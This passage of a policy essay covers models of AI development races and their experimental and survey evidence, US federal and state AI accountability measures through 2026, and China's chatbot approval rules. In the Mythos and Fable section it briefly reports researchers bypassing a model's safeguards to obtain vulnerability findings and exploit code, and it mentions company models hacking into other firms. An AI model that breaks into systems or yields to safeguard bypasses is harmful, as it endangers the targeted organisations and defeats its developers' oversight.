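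They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much faster a country would get a bomb by working harder, and physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once the estimates narrowed, the US government spent heavily on building one. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them remained uneasy until the test was over.

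Officials who believe that the next AI breakthrough is certain, close and available to whoever spends most will see more reason to accept less safety than officials who think progress is unpredictable. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warned in 2023 that hype about language models could add to the danger by encouraging this belief, since experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Rapid progress since then has weakened their example, but a false belief that a race is decisive would still do harm.

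The two models differ on whether competitors should know how well their rivals are doing. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge raises the risk of disaster. Suppose two bitter enemies (e = 1) have capabilities that fall randomly between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows its own, or each knows both, the chance is 67%. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so it cuts less. With five teams instead of two, the chance rises to 80% without this knowledge and 83% with it.

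When the model includes luck, public knowledge about both sides leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut corners drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and his co-authors conclude that such openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about m = 6.

They point to the American and Soviet race to build long-range nuclear missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed this race. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the first satellite, also in 1957, showed Americans that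 they were narrowly behind and set off the space race.

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it. The cases still matter for corporate accountability, because if companies must publish test results, the public can judge them better, but a foreign government may also learn how close the race is. In a decisive race between near equals, legislators might want companies to report safety problems publicly but share some capability measurements only with a regulator.

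Emery-Xu and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own caution and takes fewer precautions. This seems closer to AI, where companies that are behind still release powerful models. Similarly, if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy in the model chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy.

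### When catching up makes a race safer

In the original model, a bigger lead always allows more safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, disputes this. In its model, the race lasts many rounds, and the countries learn as they go. In each round, a country can deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A country that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

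Under these conditions, the most dangerous competitor can be one that is behind but still has a chance. Stafford and his co-authors compare it to a runner in a race. Runners who are level near the finish may not risk cheating, and a runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one who is slightly further ahead than that can win only by cheating. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its best technology. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy equally powerful technology with a 1% chance of disaster, because it understands the technology better.

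Whether a close race is safer depends mainly on how hostile the rivals are to each other. Moderate rivals behave roughly as Armstrong and his co-authors predicted. The laggard holds back while it is behind, and danger rises if it catches up. When the rivals are bitter enemies, a capable laggard gambles while it is behind, and catching up reduces the danger. The leader may also rush, hoping to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

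This matters for a strategy of holding a rival back, for example by denying it advanced chips. If the strategy leaves the rival far behind, the rival may stop competing. If it leaves the rival only slightly behind, hostile and still able to compete, it could make a disaster more likely. Stafford and his co-authors warn against concluding that outsiders should help a lagging state catch up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model doing so never increases the risk.

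They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither country deploys its most powerful technology while the chance of disaster from doing so is above about 20%. If engineers reduce the chance to below about 17%, both countries deploy it at every stage of the race and the overall risk rises, much as drivers might go faster with better brakes. Further improvements reduce the risk again. This is a reason to be careful about accepting a race because it funds safety research, since partial success could persuade governments to deploy technology they had been too afraid to use.

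### Do people behave like this?

The models describe what calculating competitors would do, but real people might be more careful or more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each one to act as a company in a technological race, played for money.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, far more than the earnings from any single round.

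Only the winner risked a setback, which meant losing all their money. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and that their general taste for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and those with a greater taste for risk did not choose it more often than the rest.

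The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model had predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests a larger penalty can deter some recklessness, but the evidence is weak. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

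In exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not predict, participants were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The opponent's choice roughly doubled the odds in a version of the analysis without interactions between the variables. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

There is weaker evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks. In the full analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

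To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most successful strategy is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Han and others have used similar models to study how regulation and incentives change the amount of unsafe development. *IAEA Solution* (2022) objects that Han's 2020 model leaves out competitors' strategic choices and assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. A country that causes a catastrophe may harm everyone before anyone can learn from its mistake.

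A game between individuals can show that people don't have to enjoy risk to behave recklessly in a race, and that one player's recklessness tends to go along with the other's. These findings fit the theory, and may also apply to states because officials are people too. But every participant had a rival, and without a group that played alone, the experiment could not measure how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both countries and many others.

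Governments also decide differently from anonymous strangers playing for a few pounds. They have advisers, intelligence agencies, legislatures and years to think, and they can negotiate with each other. Some of this should make them more careful. But they have more to fear from losing, and officials competing for promotion may find it hard to argue for slowing down. The experiment can't show which of these effects is stronger.

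### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to judge 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as companies or states racing to develop and use AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or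 more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts thought that practical, affordable precautions would reduce this chance to about 7%, one of the largest improvements for any risk in the survey. They apparently believed that races could be controlled to some extent. But the survey did not specify the precautions, so some experts may have imagined domestic safety rules and others a treaty between the United States and China.

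These numbers measure opinion, and they may be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people may worry more than other experts do. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a good forecasting record. The survey is also not fully independent of the theory. Its long list of contributors, many of whom served on the panel, includes Han and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have both published on the dangers of AI races.

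## What has the United States required of AI companies?

The United States is the main test of whether a government can seek dominance in AI without giving up caution and accountability. President Trump states that aim of dominance more bluntly than other leaders do, and most of the companies building frontier models are American. In January 2025 he revoked the only federal reporting requirement written for frontier models. That was consistent with his speeches, but in June 2026 his Commerce Department forced one of the American companies to shut down its newest model three days after launch.

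### A federal duty to report

The reporting duty came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to demand regular information from any company developing, or planning to develop, a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Each company had to report:

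- its training plans, and how it protected the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later adopted. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations, so officials could learn about it before anyone had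 used it to train a dangerous model.

The order was weaker than the requirement to test models that journalists often remember, as in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Until federal scientists issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to hand over the results of any relevant tests it had run, so a company that had run none had nothing to hand over. The hypothetical Corvane could exploit the same gap under California's SB 53.

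The order set no penalty, but under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing such a demand for information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would mean little to a frontier developer, though its executives would care about the prison term. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

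Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI. He wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead", and he saw building safeguards as part of leading. His order is an early example of a government pursuing a lead while asking more of companies, but it wasn't in force long enough to show whether the reports prevented any harm.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which, according to Platformer, effectively ended the testing requirements. The new order directed officials to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance, and it placed no requirements on companies. Because Biden had created the testing requirements by executive order, Trump could remove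 them the same way, without Congress.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that July, with faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security as its three pillars. The plan instructs federal agencies and does not bind companies. It directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to review whether investigations it had opened under Biden unduly burdened AI innovation. It also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

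Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and one of them puts demands on companies. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order applies only to companies that sell to the government, but it shows that the administration will set conditions on AI models when it cares about the result.

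### The fight over state law

After the federal duty ended, new obligations came mainly from the states, and Republicans in Washington tried several times to stop the states from imposing them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote suggests that many senators who wanted to beat China still did not want to take away their own states' power to regulate AI.

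In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress override state laws. Neither document requires AI companies to do anything or cancels a state law. But both put pressure on state legislators, who may hesitate to pass a bill that could lead to a lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

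Trump's order criticised Colorado's 2024 AI law in particular. The law required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Trump argued that this could force models to give false answers. In August 2025, before the order existed, Colorado's legislators had postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Complaints from local businesses probably explain more of that delay than federal pressure does.

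The laws about catastrophic risk have proved more durable. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for developers subject to the law's strictest requirements. New York's similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The requirements take effect in January 2027, and New York is creating an office to oversee them.

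These laws also protect people in other states, since anyone can read a framework that a company publishes for California. Publishing one had been voluntary. In 2024, sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires large developers that operate there to do so.

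### Mythos

The federal government's attitude changed because of one model, Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic unveiled in early April 2026. Mythos was better than any earlier model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic let only a small number of companies use it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls telling someone from the national security world that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade. The person laughed and replied that nobody had cared about AI until Mythos.

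Officials whose main aim is national power have more reason to fear a model that can break into computers than one that might discriminate against job applicants, because the first threatens banks, power stations and the military. Some in the administration began to talk about reviewing models before release, and a few compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with frontier companies to let CAISI test models before deployment.

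By May the White House had a draft executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI chief, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way".

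Yet the draft was mild. Most of it directed the government to protect its own computers. Companies could choose whether to submit their models for review, and the text already ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary review had become the upper limit of federal policy on frontier AI, when one might have expected it to be the minimum.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the May draft, with one notable change. The draft let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and the June order cut this to 30. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured both the shorter window and the voluntary terms, which others in the discussions wanted to make mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest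 executive order*).

There were practical reasons to cut the window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, and CAISI may not have the staff to review that many at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, concede that a company taking part would launch later than a rival that refused. The race models would predict this weakness in any voluntary precaution. Requiring every American developer to take part would remove the refusing company's advantage over domestic rivals, but Sacks and his allies had made sure that the review would stay voluntary.

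Days before the cancelled ceremony, the president's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. After the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, worried that the order went too far and called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction".

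### What the June order asks for

The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
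3. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems.

The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports usually give as the endpoint. They are also a maximum, so a company that offered the government a single day would still meet the terms. A company that offered nothing would face no penalty.

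The classified test in the June order is narrower than the reporting duty Trump revoked. It covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also covered models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons and models that could escape human control by deception. But under the June order the government helps examine models, whereas Biden's order largely relied on what companies chose to test.

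The White House had 60 days to write the detailed framework. It finished in August and told companies that it would not publish the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that are state of the art and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. During a review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.

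Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, because a developer cannot recall weights that anybody can download. It makes more sense if the aim is dominance, since the administration wants the world to build on American open models instead of Chinese ones. Officials may also have doubted that they could restrict open models effectively. The published record does not show which reason mattered more.

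*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot regulate such an important technology. The secrecy looked worse because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then confirmed three break-ins by its own models. Secrecy may also weaken the programme. Semafor reported industry concern that companies the White House had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about it. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

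There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or help a developer train its model to do badly on the test. That argument does not apply to the definition of a covered model or to how a company can dispute a decision.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and well before the framework existed, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version of its new model, even if they lived in the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had released both versions on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards,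 went on general sale.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. As written, the order did not restrict American users. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling Fable to Americans, including any who were criminals.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, attackers could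 have gotten most of what the shutdown denied them from other models.

The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, the problem would be far worse than Anthropic describes. Anthropic gave the more detailed account but had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge which account is right.

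The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access to Fable the next day.

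Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to both models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious misuse, set aside computing power for government research, and work toward a shared industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Rinehart, described the outcome in firmer terms, saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models as well.

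Other companies took note and cooperated with the government before releasing their models. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners, then released it publicly on July 9 after working closely with officials. Google gave the government access to a cybersecurity model before releasing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a programme advertised as voluntary had become an involuntary approval system.

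### Does discretionary power count as accountability?

The government did not publish its shutdown order, so the legal basis must still be partly inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have sent many such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Just Security analysis considers using one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a commercial AI model unprecedented in its breadth.

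A wilful violation of the act can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most decisions under the act from the ordinary law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would have had few ways to contest the order if it had wanted to.

Trump's June order ruled out a mandatory licence to release a model, but ten days later his Commerce Department effectively imposed one on a single company. The two actions did not strictly contradict each other, because the order's ban on licensing limits only what officials may do under its section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department relied on a different law. But a company reading the order to learn what the government could require of it would have been badly misled.

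The shutdown held Anthropic accountable in some ways but not others. The company had to answer to someone outside, and it lost 18 days of business, although nobody had publicly shown that Fable had harmed anyone. Disclosure fell short because Anthropic explained itself to officials, while the public learned about it from a company blog post and anonymous sources.

Supporters of the shutdown can point out that the department acted within three days of launch, on a danger that no published rule described, and that the company strengthened its safeguards as a result. A legislature would have needed months. AI changes so fast that a government without some emergency power would often be unable to act in time, and many people who want caution would be glad that somebody could stop a release at all.

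Officials can use a power like this well or badly, and outsiders can't tell which. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February after their dispute over military uses of AI. Some observers suspected a grudge. They may have been wrong, but the administration can't easily show that without giving its reasons. The article treats the sudden swing from a hands-off policy to a lockdown as evidence that regulation needs a more stable system.

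The power could also discourage work that makes AI safer. After Amazon's researchers found a weakness and the government learned of it, businesses suddenly lost a product they relied on. Other researchers may now hesitate to record a modest flaw in a partner's model. Published thresholds for government action would reduce that hesitation, and Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale for such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic has also asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer.

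In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the government would improvise in a crisis and probably overreach. The shutdown came 17 days later. Their preferred remedy might not have prevented it. Trump had by then signed a version of the order they supported, but the voluntary review was still being prepared and could do nothing about a model already on sale.

### A "morally binding" promise

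In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. The plan also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

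Independent audits go further than anything federal law has required of these companies. But "morally binding", the phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, means that no court will enforce the commitment. Its force depends on Trump. After June, a company might well keep its promise for fear of another letter from the Commerce Department, which would make the promise stronger than it looks for as long as officials care about it. A company that had stayed on good terms with the president might feel less need to keep it.

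### Suing under old laws

None of these federal measures would compensate people injured by an AI system. Corvane's sixty patients would have gained nothing from a shutdown, a classified test or a joint commitment, and would still have had to sue under ordinary state law. Such lawsuits needed no new statute, and they have become much more common.

The suit that did most to test product liability was brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in Florida in 2024 after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product, at least for alleged defects in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed that reasoning. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over their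 son's suicide, claiming negligence and a defective product.

State attorneys general can also sue a company that presents a chatbot as safer than it is. They don't need an AI law to do so, because every state already prohibits companies from misleading customers.

Liability can cost a company far more than the penalties in the new statutes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. Copyright law is unusually favorable to plaintiffs, however, because Congress has set damages for each copied work. Plaintiffs who blame a chatbot for an injury have to prove that the chatbot caused it, which is much harder, especially in cases of suicide. Courts have not yet settled how often such plaintiffs can win.

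### Congress

Congress could replace the state laws, restrict lawsuits or impose the duties that presidents have avoided. Proposals in 2026 ranged from a three-year suspension of state AI laws in the House to a plan by Senate negotiators that would preempt state laws in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. The Senate plan could leave companies facing a stronger regulator than any state has, even though it would preempt state laws.

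In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, beginning in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state rules to survive but think the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Investors sold some $2.5 trillion of technology shares in the days after the vote. Klaassen and colleagues link the sell-off to the election, though share prices cannot show whether investors feared new rules or, if so, which ones.

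Trump can still veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, so a new federal duty on AI companies needs his agreement or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Democrats will find it easier to block bills than to pass them, and they can refuse a preemption bill that offers nothing in return. Their committees don't need a new law to demand documents, including the secret framework and the letter that stopped Fable, but the White House may resist.

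### Which instruments weakened, survived and grew

| Instrument | January 2025, before Trump took office | December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reports to the federal government | Public frameworks in California, with New York to follow in January | Weakened federally, grew in the states |
| Outside testing | Voluntary, by agreement with a few companies | Voluntary, with a formal review and more pressure to join | Grew, without a legal duty |
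| Licensing | None for releasing a model | None by statute, but export law stopped one release | Grew, at officials' discretion |
| Whistleblower protection | General employment law | Specific protection in California | Grew in one state |
| Incident reporting | No duty specific to frontier models | A duty in California, with New York to follow in January | Grew in the states |
| Fines | Small, for refusing federal demands for information | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Grew, but still small for the largest companies |
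| Liability | State law, with few AI cases | The same law, with many more cases | Survived, though Congress could restrict it |

In the United States, pursuing dominance has meant abandoning some accountability, but not all of it. Trump removed a federal duty in the name of leadership and tried to remove state duties for the same reason. Much of the growth in accountability happened against his wishes, because state legislators, judges and injured families act independently of him.

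The caution that grew with Trump's approval is mostly about national security. When a model seemed able to break into important computers, the administration acted quickly and forcefully, accepting an 18-day delay for a leading American company. It has shown far less interest in requiring companies to protect ordinary customers. Child safety is a partial exception, since Trump's order on state laws spared it.

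The most powerful federal instrument is also the easiest to misuse or abandon. A later president could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement, and it may never affect a company the government favors. State laws are slower and carry small penalties, but companies can read them in advance and know that legislators must vote to change them.

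## What does China require of its AI companies?

A Chinese company needs official clearance before it can offer the public a chatbot that might sway opinion, and no American statute requires that. To get clearance, the company mainly has to show that its chatbot will not produce content the Communist Party forbids. These rules weaken arguments like the one Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made in September 2026. He said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

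### Getting a chatbot approved

The Chinese state invested heavily in AI and regulated it little from 2017 to early 2020, a period Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era". As new products appeared, officials added rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023, and chatbots and other generative AI in August 2023.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) traces the CAC's interest in content to its predecessor, which was part of the Communist Party's propaganda department. The CAC takes its authority from a commission that President Xi Jinping chairs.

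A company that wants to launch a chatbot has to do three things first:

1. **Test it.** In 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out what officials look for. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making it refuse to discuss politics at all.
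2. **Submit a security assessment to the CAC.** Lawyers cited by Zhang found this more stringent than older assessments of online services, and said it took considerable time.
3. **File its algorithm with the CAC**, explaining what the algorithm is for and how it works.

Eleven companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, received approval on August 31, 2023, about two weeks after the generative AI rules took effect. By January 2024, according to Baidu's founder, Robin Li, Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models and regulators had approved about 40. Some of the rest may not have needed approval, because a company can build a model, study it or sell it to other businesses without it. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

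### After launch

The company remains responsible for what its chatbot produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the chatbot from generating it, remove it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithm. The company must help them, and they must keep its trade secrets confidential, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023).

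Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One label is visible to users, and another is hidden in the file's data so that platforms can detect it. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reported that four agencies issued the rules together and that a mandatory national standard prescribes how to apply the labels. Companies seem to have taken the rules seriously. Caixin Global (2025) found that several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the video platform Douyin, had introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.

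| Duty | Main enforcer | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | CAC | Warning, then a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
| Security assessment | CAC and its local offices | No launch, or suspension of the service |
| Preventing banned content | CAC, with other ministries | Up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases, suspension or closure |
| Protecting personal data | CAC | Up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual revenue |
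| Labelling | CAC, the police, and the industry and broadcasting regulators | Whatever existing laws provide, as the labelling rules set no fines of their own |

Most of these fines are small for a large company, which has more to fear from suddenly losing its customers. Shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Between 2020 and 2022, a wider crackdown on technology companies wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and Zhang thinks its unpredictability scared investors away. But the crackdown may also have helped China in the AI race. Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that officials used it to push large companies out of consumer apps and into core technologies, including AI.

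Officials have kept adding rules in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, mentions AI for the first time and raises the maximum fines. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, described in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules for companion chatbots, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) calls a new mass phenomenon. The draft would require a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, a danger that American families have mostly had to raise in court after a death.

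China still has no single AI law. A Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that the government was speeding up research into one.

### Where Beijing gave way

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023. By July, when it issued the final text, six other regulators had joined it, as Library of Congress' *China* (2023) records, including the ministries responsible for science and industry. The final text was much milder:

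- The draft required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final text requires one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- It exempts research, internal use and products for businesses, as long as the public in China can't use them.
- Companies no longer have to guarantee that training data and answers are true. They have to take appropriate measures, which Zhang compares to a negligence standard.
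- The draft gave a company three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final text has no deadline.
- The draft's own fine, of up to 100,000 yuan, also disappeared.

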